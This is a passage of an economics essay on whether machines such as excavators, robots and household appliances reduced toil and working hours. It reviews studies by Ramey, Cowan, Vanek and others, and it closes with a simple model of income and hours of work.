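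It is harder to say how much healthier diggers became. The American injury records that economists use for individual workplaces start in 1996, long after backhoes had spread, so the best evidence concerns a later machine, the industrial robot. In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared local labour markets across the United States from 2005 to 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) led to about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with an average of 7.1. Because these are rates per worker, a smaller factory workforce would not by itself explain the drop. To rule out local causes that might affect both robot use and injuries, the researchers predicted robot numbers from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe.

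The headline figure is based on a larger increase in robots than the one that took place. Robot numbers rose by 0.37 per 1,000 workers over the period, which works out to about one fewer injury per 300 workers. Injuries that keep people off work, the most serious category, did not fall significantly. VoxDev, a site where economists summarise research on development, reports that robots also made workplaces safer in Chinese cities.

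Robots are only an analogy for excavators. In the industry's statistics, a machine counts as a robot only if it runs without a human operator, so a backhoe does not. The drop in injuries was found in manufacturing, and the estimate for construction was far too imprecise to use. Still, both machines take over heavy, repetitive movements, so the backhoe probably did at least as much for diggers' backs as robots did for factory workers.

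Gihleb and colleagues also found harms in the United States that the liberation argument would not predict. A one-standard-deviation increase in an area's exposure to robots raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by about 10 per cent and the number of days people reported poor mental health by about 15 per cent. Suicide rates did not change significantly. In Germany, where the data followed the same individuals over time, robots reduced disability by about 5 per cent and physically demanding work by about 4 per cent, but had no significant effect on mental health or on satisfaction with work and life.

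They attribute the contrast to robots' different effects on jobs. Most German manufacturing workers kept theirs, and service jobs grew, while robots in the United States reduced employment and wages. The American health figures cover everyone in an area, including people who had lost factory jobs and people who feared they would. On this explanation, Americans suffered because their livelihoods were at risk, and there is no evidence that they missed the physical work. The German finding is not settled, however, because an earlier study by Abeliansky and Beulmann used similar data and found a decline in mental health.

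### How work has felt since 1950

Robots are one small part of a long movement away from physical labour. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl (2018), in *The Changing (Dis-)Utility of Work*, estimated how that movement changed the experience of paid work in the United States. They knew of no consistent record of how people felt about particular jobs in the past, so they relied on recent survey answers. In a government survey in 2010, 2012 and 2013, people rated from 0 to 6 how happy, sad, stressed, tired and in pain they had felt during particular activities, and how meaningful they had found them. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl averaged the ratings of work within each of twelve groups of occupations. They then calculated what the national average would have been if workers in each group had felt as they did in the survey but had been spread across the groups as they were in 1950.

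By this measure, work has become less painful and less tiring for both sexes. Women moved into occupations that they find happier and more meaningful, with no change in stress, while men moved into occupations that they find more stressful, less happy and less meaningful. The changes are small, and none of the six averages for the workforce as a whole moved by more than 0.2 points.

Much of the difference between men and women comes from how they feel about the same kinds of job. Women who work as factory operators or assemblers report less happiness and meaning than other working women, while men in those jobs report more than other working men. So when factories employed fewer men and women, average happiness and meaning rose for women and fell for men. Meaning fell mainly among men with less education, who are also the most likely to have dug trenches.

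That loss may not be real, because people who find most of life meaningful will say the same of their jobs, whatever the job is like. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl therefore ran a second calculation, which compared each person's feelings at work with their feelings during other activities. Farming then dropped from very high to quite low in meaning for men, service work rose, and the trend in meaning for men changed from a fall to a rise. The second method is also flawed, since a good job may make someone happier at home too. Anyone citing this study to show that men lost meaning when they left the land and the factory should mention that the result depends on the method.

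The method is poorly suited to excavators because it registers a change only when people move from one occupation to another. A labourer who swapped a shovel for an excavator stayed in construction, which employs about the same share of the workforce as it did in 1950, so his pain score is the same before and after. Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl recognise the problem and mention miners who now run heavy machinery instead of swinging a pickaxe. The true reduction in pain is probably larger than their estimate.

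Some people miss physical work. A commentary in From the New World concedes that it had a "vitality" which office workers try to replace with weightlifting. It replies that the factory jobs people now remember fondly were also products of new technology, and replaced far deadlier work such as mining. The weightlifting example supports the liberation argument better than this history does. If exertion was the valuable part of digging, people can now get it without digging trenches, and can choose when to exercise and how much to lift. But weightlifting replaces only the exercise, since it doesn't earn them a wage or produce a drain.

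### The canal and the spoons

Economists have a favourite story about hand digging. *Want Progress?*, in The Daily Economy, quotes the version that Stephen Moore told in the Wall Street Journal. In it, Milton Friedman visits an Asian country in the 1960s and sees men digging a canal with shovels. When he asks why there are so few machines, an official explains that the canal is a jobs programme. Friedman replies that he thought they were trying to build a canal, and that if they want jobs, they should give the workers spoons.

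The details of the story vary. Marginal Revolution's *The Lesson of the Spoons* sets it in China. In *Milton Friedman Shovels Vs. Spoons Story*, Perry (2006) has Friedman notice road builders from a car in an unnamed country. Friedman may well have told the story, but he didn't invent it. The Daily Economy traces it to a Philadelphia newspaper of 1901, eleven years before he was born. In that version, two Irishmen who seem to be out of work watch a steam shovel, and one complains that it is "taking the bread out of the mouths of a hundred laborers". A bystander asks why they don't want a thousand men hired and given teaspoons instead, and the Irishmen laugh and concede the point.

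The joke takes the official's reasoning further than he would. If a canal is better when it takes more hours of work to dig, then worse tools always improve it. The builder's trench takes eight labour-hours with a backhoe and 126 with shovels. It would take 4,000 with teaspoons, assuming each holds 10 millilitres and a scoop takes two seconds. Nobody thinks teaspoons are the best method, so the hours of work cannot be what makes a canal worth building.

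Friedman also made the argument in print, in a passage from *Free to Choose* (1980) that Cafe Hayek (2025) reproduces. He and Rose Friedman attack the idea that tariffs are good because they create jobs. If jobs were all that mattered, they write, people could dig holes and fill them in again. They allow that work is "sometimes its own reward", but say that mostly "it is the price we pay to get the things we want".

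The bystander's argument about canals is sound, but it doesn't answer the Irishman, who was asking how a hundred labourers would eat rather than claiming that shovelling is good in itself. Marginal Revolution gives a better answer. It argues that if low-skilled workers can't find jobs, the government should subsidise their wages and leave the machines alone, because a more productive economy has more wealth to pay for the subsidy. That would help the labourers if the subsidy were enacted. The Daily Economy goes further and asserts that Chinese workers who lost their jobs to automated factories found better-paid ones, but showing that displaced workers generally do so would take evidence about labour markets, which the shovel example can't provide.

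The story also assumes that machines were the cheaper way to dig. In the trench example, shovels use about 118 more labour-hours, and the backhoe runs for four hours. Hand digging is therefore cheaper if an hour of backhoe hire costs more than about thirty times a labourer's hourly wage. Hire costs far less than that in a rich country today, but it could well have cost more in a poor one in the 1960s, where wages were tiny and a contractor would have had to import the machine, its parts and perhaps its driver. A government there might have chosen shovels on cost alone, but the official in the joke gives a different reason and so loses the argument.

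### A canal dug to keep people busy

In a 2016 column in The Japan Times, the economist Noah Smith replied that to many people outside the profession, the spoons story shows "a willful ignorance about the importance of work and human dignity". He had proposed that the government help people into jobs instead of just sending them money, and he expected critics to call this make-work. He argued that people want to be rewarded for effort and dislike feeling like cheats or dupes. A janitor in Texas earns far more than one in the Philippines for the same work, so few people believe that the market wage measures what a person's effort deserves. In his view, workers paid more than the market rate can still take pride in their jobs.

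Smith's evidence is limited. He mentions homeless people in Albuquerque who said that city jobs made them feel "human again", and the Job Corps, a training programme whose participants became more likely to marry. In both cases, people gained an income and a routine along with the work, so we can't tell from these examples how much of the benefit came from the work itself. They are still some evidence that people can get more than money from a publicly funded job.

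He also concedes more to Friedman than his tone suggests. He agrees that people who had to build a road with spoons would find the work silly. He thinks dignity comes from work with "tangible, visible value", and his examples of repairing pavements, caring for old people and teaching smaller classes all produce something that somebody needs.

A government might have a canal dug by hand solely to keep people busy. If the canal will never carry boats or water fields, it is like the Friedmans' refilled holes, and Smith's argument gives no reason to dig it. The labourers would have a wage and company, but they could hardly take pride in it as a canal once they learned why it was being dug. Graeber would have called this a bullshit job. The government could keep the purpose secret, but the diggers' self-respect would then depend on their not finding out.

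The harder case is a canal that farmers do need, where the government leaves an excavator idle so that more people can dig. The finished canal is visibly useful, and the labourers can take some pride in it, but most of their hours were needed only because the government chose not to use the machine. Smith thinks workers given spoons would realise that the work was contrived, and there is no obvious reason why workers given shovels wouldn't realise the same once they had watched an excavator at work. They might mind less, because a shovel is an ordinary tool for digging, while being handed a spoon is insulting. That is a guess, and neither Smith nor Friedman offers evidence on it.

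Smith's own proposals suggest a solution: let the excavator dig the canal and pay the labourers to do something that still needs people. Friedman's objection to wasted labour doesn't apply here, although he might well have objected to the taxes. Their real disagreement is about what happens after the machine arrives. Smith asks what the diggers will do next and whether they can respect that work, which Friedman's story leaves out.

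### Which premises digging supports

Digging supports the task premise about as strongly as a single example can. The excavator took over work that was heavy and mostly dull, and left people only a small fraction of it to do by hand. Even Smith, who defends publicly funded work, doesn't call for a return to hand digging.

The time premise holds less well. The backhoe saves 118 labour-hours on one trench, but the contractor decides how to use them, and after four hours the driver starts another trench instead of going home. Easier work can even weaken the demand for shorter hours, because people will put up with more of it. The economists Epstein and Kimball conclude that when better jobs significantly change how much people work, the gain in welfare tends to be large. Easier work without shorter hours would satisfy someone who hoped only for less toil, but it would disappoint Keynes or Russell,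 who hoped for more leisure.

The digging rates don't bear on the income premise, though the contrast between American and German robots suggests that a great deal depends on it. On the meaning premise, the spoons story leaves out what the canal diggers themselves thought. No movement has formed to bring back hand digging, which is some evidence that they lost little they valued in the task itself. But people can be glad to stop digging by hand and still miss the gang they worked with, or the standing that came with a steady wage.

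The excavator case gives the least support to the extension premise. An excavator only moves earth, so a displaced digger could look for almost any other kind of work. From the New World expects AI to follow the same pattern by taking over tax filings, compliance forms and other paperwork that "no one wants to do". Even if AI begins with those tasks, the excavator case doesn't show how many others it will take over.

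## Dishwashers, washing machines and hours of housework

The contractor who owned the excavator decided how to use the hours it saved. A family that buys a dishwasher, by contrast, does its own dishes, so no employer can fill the saved time with more work. If the time premise holds anywhere, it should hold for housework, but researchers have argued since 1974 over whether household machines saved any time at all.

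### Counting the hours

People are bad at estimating how many hours of housework they do. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, cites surveys in which the hours people reported for all their activities added up to between 187 and 250 a week, when a week has only 168. In a time diary, people avoid this problem by writing down what they do through a whole day, usually in steps of five to fifteen minutes. The two methods can give very different results. When sociologists asked married mothers in Muncie, Indiana, about a typical weekday in 1978, 52 per cent of those in working-class families put their basic housework at under four hours. In national diaries from 1975, 77 per cent of married mothers without a college degree recorded under four hours.

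Diaries can also miss work done alongside another activity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only a person's main activity, so an hour spent cooking while watching a toddler counts as cooking, not childcare. An hour spent reading while the washing machine runs counts as leisure, which seems right.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as housework. Ramey measures home production, the unpaid work that a household does for itself but could pay somebody else to do. That covers cooking, cleaning and laundry, but also shopping, paying bills and looking after children. A broader definition gives a much higher total. In 2025, American women averaged 16.7 hours a week on household activities such as cooking, cleaning and lawn care. The total rises to 20.9 hours with care of household members, and to 26.3 with shopping as well. For men, the three figures are 11.1, 13.6 and 17.9.

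The choice of which tasks to count as housework affects the trend in hours as well as the total. The sociologist Allison Daminger concludes in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that the time women spent on cooking, dishwashing and laundry clearly fell over the twentieth century, while the time they spent on shopping and especially childcare rose. Much of the disagreement over whether appliances save time is therefore about which of these tasks to count.

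### The fall since 1965

Josephine Cochrane, who made the first commercially successful dishwasher, meant it for women at home but sold it mainly to hotels and restaurants. It cost $350 in 1911, about $12,000 in today's money, and few homes then had the electricity and piped hot water to run it. According to Works in Progress' *Washer woman* (2025), about 7 per cent of American homes had a dishwasher in 1960 and about 73 per cent in 2020. Married women's housework fell from 34 hours a week in 1965 to 18 in 2010, while married men's rose from 5 to 10.

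Conversable Economist describes those 16 hours as an extraordinary gain of more than two hours a day for women, and attributes it partly to labour-saving technology. The couple's combined housework fell by only 11 hours, from 39 hours a week in 1965 to 28 in 2010, because the husband did five hours more.

The dishwasher can explain only a little of this. Suppose it saves a household half an hour a day, or 3.5 hours a week. The share of families with one rose from 14 to 70 per cent between 1965 and 2010, so the average saving per family would be 56 per cent of 3.5 hours, or about two hours a week. Works in Progress also says the dishwasher was not the only cause.

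Women's move into paid work accounts for some of the rest, because women with jobs do less housework. But it can't account for all of it, since women without jobs cut back even more. *45-Year Trends in Women’s Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* found that from 1965 to 2010, time spent on household management fell by 6.8 hours a week among employed women and by 16.6 among women without jobs.

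Men's share of housework has risen for reasons that seem to have little to do with machines. Married women did about seven times as much housework as their husbands in the 1960s and about twice as much by the mid-1990s, according to Science News' *Married men are doing more cleaning and laundry than in the past*. After 2003, men took on more of the cooking, cleaning and laundry. The sociologist Melissa Milkie and colleagues think this probably reflects changed behaviour or norms, according to a summary of their study by the Maryland Population Research Center (2025). They attribute most of the further fall in women's housework to changes in the population's make-up.

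### Vanek's constant hours

The case against the claim that appliances reduced housework starts with diaries that the US government paid for under a 1925 law. Over the next three decades, more than 3,000 housewives, most of them on farms, recorded everything they did for a week. In a 1974 Scientific American article, Joann Vanek compared twelve of these diary studies with a national survey from 1965. She found that full-time housewives in the mid-1960s spent slightly more time on home production than those in the 1920s. Within the early studies, women with electricity and plumbing spent as much time on it as women without them.

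Ramey's breakdown shows how the total could stay the same while the work changed:

| Hours a week | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | All housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and clearing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and upkeep, indoors and out | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Clothing, including laundry and sewing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after other people, young or old | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
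| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

The 1965 housewives spent eight fewer hours a week on food and clothing than the town housewives of the 1920s, but the two groups' total weekly housework differed by about half an hour.

The extra errands were not obviously an improvement. In the 1920s, 55 per cent of farm wives named cooking as their favourite task and 13 per cent named childcare, while laundry and cleaning came last. Americans still ranked cooking above childcare in 1985. So some of the time housewives saved came from the chore they liked best, which counts against the task premise. Daminger views the exchange more favourably, because many people think time with their children is better spent than time cleaning.

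### Cleaner sheets and no maid

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered the best-known explanation for the constant hours. Part of it is rebound through higher standards. In Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, she describes rugs that families used to drag outside and beat twice a year, and that housewives with vacuum cleaners went over every week. Men gave up removable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to go in the wash. Housewives began to change both sheets each week, where they had once moved the top sheet to the bottom and added one fresh one. By the 1980s, she writes, the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. (The larger fall in Ramey's clothing row probably owes a good deal to ready-made clothes, since that row includes sewing and mending.)

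Cowan also points to the loss of servants. Between 1900 and 1920, the number of household servants per thousand Americans fell from 98.9 to 58.0, and immigration limits reduced it further in the 1920s. General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid because it did not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. A housewife who had employed a maid now did the vacuuming herself, so her hours went up. Two middle-class wives in Muncie told researchers in the 1920s that their labor-saving devices just about offset their lack of a maid.

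This part of Cowan's account is more favourable to the machines than it first appears. Ramey estimates that, averaged over all households, servants supplied about eight hours of work a week per household in 1900 and one hour by 1950. If housewives' hours hardly changed while servants' hours fell so much, the total labour of running a home fell too.

Finally, Cowan argues that work moved from other people to mothers. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), she describes how stoves, piped water and factory goods relieved men and children of chores such as chopping wood and carrying water, but left women with the cooking and cleaning. The car then added driving to the housewife's work, as grocers and bakers stopped delivering, doctors stopped visiting, and children who had once walked to school needed lifts. The rise in shopping and travel between the 1920s and 1965 fits her account of the car well.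 The diaries give less support to a shift of chores from men and children to women in the same period. Husbands in the 1920s already did only two or three hours of housework a week, and eight studies spread over seventy years put schoolchildren's share at about the same level throughout. If men and children did hand over their chores, they mostly did so before the diaries began.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr instead attributes the higher standards to new knowledge about health. Appliances spread just as the public was learning about germs and nutrition, and housewives came to believe that a clean house and good meals would keep their families healthy. On his account, families gained better health from the machines, which is a real benefit even though it doesn't appear as free time in time-use diaries.

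In economic theory, better appliances can either reduce or increase hours of housework. A better washing machine cleans more clothes per hour of laundry work, and a household can respond by spending fewer hours on laundry or by washing more. Ramey shows in a simple model that the outcome depends on how readily households substitute machines for their own labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which appliances per hour of housework rise when wages go up by 1 per cent relative to the price of appliances. Cheaper appliances shift hours from housework to paid work if the elasticity is above 1, and from paid work to housework if it is below 1. If it is exactly 1, the balance doesn't change. Ramey estimates an elasticity of about 0.8 from American data for the whole century, but she regards the figure as only suggestive.

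### Ramey's reconstruction

Economists had objected that the women who kept diaries in the 1920s were not typical. Ramey tried to correct for this with detailed tables from one of the early studies. A housewife who had attended high school and had no children did about 44 hours of home production a week. Each child added almost two hours. A youngest child under one added 17 more, and a youngest child between one and five added seven more. Women who had never been to high school did six hours more than those who had. Ramey then applied these numbers to census averages for each decade and estimated that married housewives did 58 hours a week in 1900 and 52.5 in 1960. Schooling accounts for almost four hours of the fall, since the share of housewives with an elementary education or less dropped from 95 to 32 per cent.

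The calculation assumes that appliances had no effect, so it supports that conclusion only if its predictions match later diaries. The national survey of 1965 measured 51.8 hours a week, less than an hour from what the 1920s formula predicts for 1960. Ramey also worked backwards from the 1965 diaries, and the resulting formula predicts 51.8 hours for the women of the 1920s, who had recorded 52.7. If electricity and washing machines had greatly reduced housewives' hours between those dates, both predictions should have been far off.

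She then added estimates for employed women, men, children and the elderly:

| Hours of home production a week | 1900 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| Men aged 18 to 64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Whole population, including children | 16.4 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

Women's hours of housework fell by about six up to 1965 and by about twelve more by 2005, while men's rose by thirteen over the century. The average for the whole population rose by about two hours because children, who do little housework, fell from 40 to 25 per cent of the population. If the age mix had stayed as it was in 1900, Ramey's estimates for each age group would give an average of about 15.5 hours in 2005, slightly less than in 1900.

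The early figures are less reliable than the later ones. Nobody collected time diaries nationally in 1900, and the figure for men that year is projected back from the 1920s. But Ramey calculates that even quite large errors for everyone except housewives would add only 2.6 hours to the average working-age adult's weekly housework in 1900.

Many economists had believed that housework fell by much more. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives' work fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced his figure partly to a survey of sixty Pennsylvania families from 1912 to 1914. Housewives in the survey reported doing 56 hours of housework a week themselves, while the whole household, including servants, did 102. Lebergott had mistakenly used the table for the household, and his other source was a social activist's hypothetical example.

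The timing is the most serious difficulty for the view that machines reduced housework. Electricity, running water and most appliances spread between 1900 and 1950. By 1941, 52 per cent of American households had the use of an electric washing machine, and by 1960 about 70 per cent had a vacuum cleaner. Yet half of the century's fall in women's hours of housework came in the decade after 1965. Anyone who credits technology has to argue that the later inventions mattered more, and Ramey wonders whether TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester did more than washing machines and vacuum cleaners. After allowing for family size and schooling, married housewives' hours fell by about seven a week in that decade. Laundry and clothing care accounted for three of those hours and cooking and clearing up for two, while childcare didn't change. This fits her suggestion, although Cowan observes that no-iron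 fabrics also added to the household wash, because people stopped sending shirts and sheets out. Ramey mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as other possible causes and leaves the question open.

*Housework now takes much less time* (Gershuny and Harms, 2016) challenges Vanek's claim more directly. It compares the original diaries of the 1920s and 1930s, many of which have turned up in the US National Archives, with recent ones to refute the idea that housework time never declined. The comparison covers rural women over 85 years, extending well past 1965. Ramey also finds a large fall after 1965, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

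### Comparing owners with non-owners

All these historical comparisons use time as a proxy for appliance ownership, because more homes have appliances now than in the past. In *Appliances and their impact*, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) instead compared people who had a given machine with people who did not, using a 1997 Australian survey that combined time diaries with a list of the appliances in each home. They found that appliances rarely reduced women's unpaid work and in some cases were associated with more of it.

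Jonathan Gershuny, a sociologist who had long argued that domestic technology saves time, replied within the year in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004). He accused them of mistaking differences between people for changes in how people behave over time, and wrote that they had acknowledged this risk but made the mistake anyway. He added that their data were less rare than they claimed, because many diary studies since 1980 had recorded appliances.

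Two hypothetical families of four illustrate the trap. The first cooks from scratch every night and spends ten hours a week washing up by hand. The second lives mostly on takeaways and spends three. The first family then buys a dishwasher, which cuts its washing-up to six hours, while the second doesn't buy one.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family that buys a dishwasher | 10 hours | 6 hours | −4 |
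| Family that doesn't | 3 hours | 3 hours | 0 |
| Difference between them | 7 hours | 3 hours | |

The dishwasher saved the family four hours of washing up, but a survey taken afterwards finds that they still spend three hours more on it than the family without one, so the machine appears to add three hours. Comparing families of the same size doesn't help, because these two are the same size. The researcher would need to know how much each family cooked before the purchase. Statisticians call such hidden differences unmeasured heterogeneity.

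Comparing owners with non-owners can also overstate the time that appliances save. People who hate housework may buy more appliances and also clean less, so some of the difference in hours would exist without the appliances. Gershuny's objection therefore shows that the comparison is a poor test, but not how much time a dishwasher saves. It also weakens part of the case for Vanek's view. Her finding that women with and without electricity worked equally long relies on the same kind of comparison, as does a similar result of Ramey's for the 1920s, and women with electricity may well have had larger houses to clean. Ramey's estimate of the effect of electricity and plumbing is close to zero, plus or minus about three and a half hours a week. The predictions between the 1920s and 1965 don't depend on this estimate.

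Comparing decades doesn't isolate the effect of appliances, because family size, women's jobs, fabrics and attitudes changed over the same period. The best evidence would come from housework diaries kept in the same homes before and after they bought a machine, ideally compared with diaries from similar homes that didn't buy one.

### An hour at the washboard

Cowan divides labour into time and energy, and says the history of laundry shows that a machine can save one without the other. The hand-cranked washers of the late nineteenth century may have saved time, since they washed four shirts at once, but somebody still had to fill and empty the tub by hand and put each piece through a wringer. Early vacuum cleaners were so heavy that cleaning a carpet with them took more energy than using a hard broom, as a home economist found by strapping a metabolism meter to a student. The later electric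 machines did relieve people of drudgery, and Cowan remarks that nobody who has washed a sheet by hand without hot running water would want to go back.

*Labor saved, calories lost* (Lanningham-Foster, Nysse and Levine, 2003) measured some of this relief by recording how much energy 122 healthy adults in Minnesota used on set tasks, by hand and with machines. Machines cut the energy used to wash clothes from 45 to 27 kilocalories a day, or 40 per cent, and to wash dishes from 80 to 54, or about a third. The researchers were worried about obesity and saw the lost exercise as a drawback. Their figures probably understate how much work a washing machine would have saved a woman in 1900, who might also have had to pump the water, carry it in and heat it on a stove.

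Households can spend equal hours on housework and still do very unequal work. A study of small towns in Mississippi in 1943 found that black and white housewives both spent about 53 hours a week on home production. Most of the black families had no water supply in the house, and only two of the 39 poorest had a kitchen sink. Ramey argues that poor households kept their hours down by having less to clean and by going without clean clothes and a clean house, which were luxuries. A tap would have made their work lighter and their children cleaner without reducing the hours recorded in their diaries.

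Time spent on laundry also seems to have fallen eventually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected household activities* gives 2025 figures that work out to about 1.8 hours a week for women and half an hour for men. The figure for women includes those with jobs and those who live alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the 6.2 hours of 1964, but the difference is large.

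### Who gains when there is no employer

Marx thought that saved hours turned into more output because the machine's owner wanted the output. That can't explain why hours of housework barely changed for decades, since no capitalist set the length of the day at home. Families bought the machines and then wanted more clean shirts. Saved hours can evidently turn into more output without an employer, so abolishing employers, as Wilde hoped to, would not be enough to prevent it.

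The household has a choice that the excavator driver lacks. A family that is content to change its sheets once a fortnight can buy a washing machine, keep its old standards and have all the time saved as free time. Few families did this, and it's hard to tell how freely they chose. Daminger notes that a woman in the 1950s had to meet a much higher standard than her mother to count as a good housekeeper. In Keynes's terms, a spotless house had become partly a relative need, and each family's new washing machine raised the standard for the neighbours.

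In a household, the person who enjoys a clean shirt may not be the one who washes it. If a husband starts changing his shirt every day because washing is now easy, he gets the benefit and his wife does the extra laundry. Bittman and colleagues found that the division of housework between men and women was "remarkably resistant to technological innovation". Owning the machine protects the person who does the washing from extra work only if that person also has a say in how much washing there is.

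Many women used the relief from heavy housework to take on a paid job. Some economists call appliances "engines of liberation" that released women into the labour market, but Ramey finds that the dates don't fit, and Cowan thinks most women took jobs because they needed the money. She thinks the machines let women work a "double day" of paid work and housework without ruining their health. By her figures, employed housewives still did about 35 hours of housework a week on top of their jobs. The machines fulfilled the modest promise of less toil, and paid jobs may have given women better work and an income of their own, but whether women gained leisure also depends on their paid hours.

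Many households in the early twentieth century, including some very poor ones, hired a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. Cowan writes that the electric washer "spelled doom" for both, since a housewife's labour was free and a household had to pay for the machine only once. Like the men with shovels, laundresses lost both heavy work and the wages for it.

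## How much saved labour has become free time

Families who bought washing machines ended up washing more clothes, though no employer told them to. In paid work, an employer usually sets the hours, but people who produce more may also earn more, and they could take some of the gain as time off. Keynes expected them to take most of it that way. In 1930 he predicted a fifteen-hour work week in a hundred years' time, and there is now nearly a century of evidence on that prediction.

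### Keynes's forecast so far

Keynes was right about output. Ramey and Francis (2009) reconstructed how Americans divided their time between paid work, housework, school and leisure from 1900 to 2005. They calculate that output per hour of work had risen 5.6-fold since 1930, already within the four-to-eightfold range Keynes gave for living standards in 2030, while leisure had risen by 3 per cent.

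Americans worked about 47 hours a week in Keynes's day, according to Econlib, an economics website. Productivity is now 5.6 times higher, so a fifteen-hour week would produce nearly twice as much as a 47-hour week did then. Yet full-time workers still averaged 42 hours a week in 2024, and all workers averaged 34.

Ramey estimates that men aged 25 to 54, including those without jobs, averaged 50 hours of paid work a week in 1900, 41 in 1940 and 37 in 2005. This fall is smaller than the well-known drop in the factory week from 60 hours to 40, because factories employed only a fifth of workers in 1900, and farm and government workers had shorter average weeks. Over the century, women aged 25 to 54 increased their paid work by 18 hours a week, so the combined average for both sexes hardly changed. Men also did more housework and women did less, so the two sexes largely swapped work.

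Leisure grew mainly for the young and the old:

| Age | Change in weekly leisure, 1900 to 2005 |
|---|---|
| 14 to 17 | about 6 hours more |
| 18 to 24 | about 5 hours more |
| 25 to 54 | no change |
| 55 to 64 | about 5 hours more |
| 65 and over | 14 hours more |

Teenagers gave up far more paid work than the table suggests, but most of that time went to school. People aged 25 to 54 had gained five hours of leisure by 1980 but lost them by 2005.

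Americans also live longer, and they spend many of the extra years retired. Ramey calls free time "a dream deferred until later in life". Someone born in 1890 who reached 14 could expect about 96,000 hours of leisure over the rest of their life, and someone born in 2000 can expect about 143,000. That is 26 per cent of all their time, up from 24 per cent.

These results depend on what counts as leisure. Ramey and Francis count most childcare as work. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst classified activities differently and found that leisure rose by four to nine hours a week between 1965 and 2003. But even nine hours is far less than the roughly thirty that Keynes's forecast implied.

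### Before 1900 and outside the United States

Counting from 1900 leaves out much of the progress. American working hours fell throughout the nineteenth century, according to *Expansion of Leisure Time*, an encyclopedia article that calls the campaign for shorter hours one of the longest and broadest movements in the country's history. Most industrial nations had similar campaigns at about the same time. The article also reports that hours fell by nearly 16 per cent between 1900 and 1920, though Ramey warns that older estimates of this kind rely too heavily on data from factories.

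An employer who shortens the working day when competitors do not is at a disadvantage, as in Russell's pin factory. Unions and legislators worked on this problem. Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required employers to pay many workers time and a half for overtime, which from 1940 meant hours beyond forty a week. The Act does not explain most of the fall in men's hours, since nine of the thirteen hours had gone by 1940. Rising wages, union pressure and the Depression all came before it. But it gave employers a reason not to lengthen the week again when business recovered.

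Europe provides better evidence that technology alone doesn't determine hours. In the early 1970s, the French and the Germans worked at least as much as Americans. By 2023, according to the OECD, the average German worker put in about 1,340 hours a year and the average American worker about 1,800. This is partly because more Germans work part-time, but German workers have much the same machines and produce nearly as much per hour.

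Economists disagree about what caused the gap. Edward Prescott attributed it to taxes, which reduce what a European gains by working an extra hour. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote argued that unions and labour regulations explain most of it, because unions in declining industries demanded shorter hours to share out the remaining jobs. On either account, Europeans got more free time from similar technology because their governments or unions made different choices.

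### Why a raise need not shorten the week

A higher wage affects how long people choose to work in two opposite ways. Each hour off costs more in lost pay, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). But the worker is also richer and can afford more time off, which is a reason to work less (the income effect). Keynes assumed that the income effect would be stronger. Ramey and Francis conclude that in the United States the two have roughly cancelled out.

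A small model shows how that can happen. Suppose a worker's wellbeing is

U = ln(c) − v(h)

where c is weekly spending, h is weekly hours of work, and v(h) is the burden of working those hours. The logarithm means that a 1 per cent rise in spending is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. If all the worker's income comes from a wage w, then c = wh, and

U = ln(w) + ln(h) − v(h)

The wage is now in a separate term, which the choice of hours doesn't affect. The best h doesn't depend on w, because it is where 1/h equals v′(h), the burden of one more hour. Intuitively, for someone working 40 hours, one more hour raises income by a fortieth, whether the job pays $20 an hour or $160.

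Now add an income T that the worker receives whether or not they work, so that c = wh + T. The condition becomes

w / (wh + T) = v′(h)

An extra hour now raises total income by a smaller fraction, so the worker stops sooner. Suppose v(h) = h²/3,200, so that the best choice for someone with no other income is 40 hours.

| | Hourly wage | Weekly income that doesn't depend on work | Hours chosen | Total weekly income |
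|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | $0 | 40 | $800 |
| Wage doubles | $40 | $0 | 40 | $1,600 |
| Wage rises eightfold | $160 | $0 | 40 | $6,400 |
| A payment instead of a raise | $20 | $1,200 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Half of doubled output goes to a shared fund | $20 | $566 | 28 | $1,131 |

Doubling the wage and paying $1,200 a week both bring the worker's weekly income to $1,600, but the payment halves the working week while the raise leaves it unchanged. The form in which people receive the gains from a machine can therefore matter as much as the size of those gains. Keynes's prediction holds only if the value of extra spending falls faster than the logarithm implies, or if people receive the gains as something other than hourly pay. For hours to keep falling, the payment must also grow faster than wages, because hours depend only on the ratio of the payment T to the wage w.

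The last row is more realistic than the one above it because it accounts for who finances the payment. Productivity has doubled to $40 an hour, but the worker keeps only $20 and the rest goes into a fund that everyone shares equally. Everyone works about 28 hours, but by the model's measure they are slightly worse off than if they had received the whole $40 and worked 40 hours. A worker who can choose any number of hours, and who cares only about their own spending and effort, has no reason to want a shorter week imposed, so the case for imposing one has to depend on something the model leaves out.

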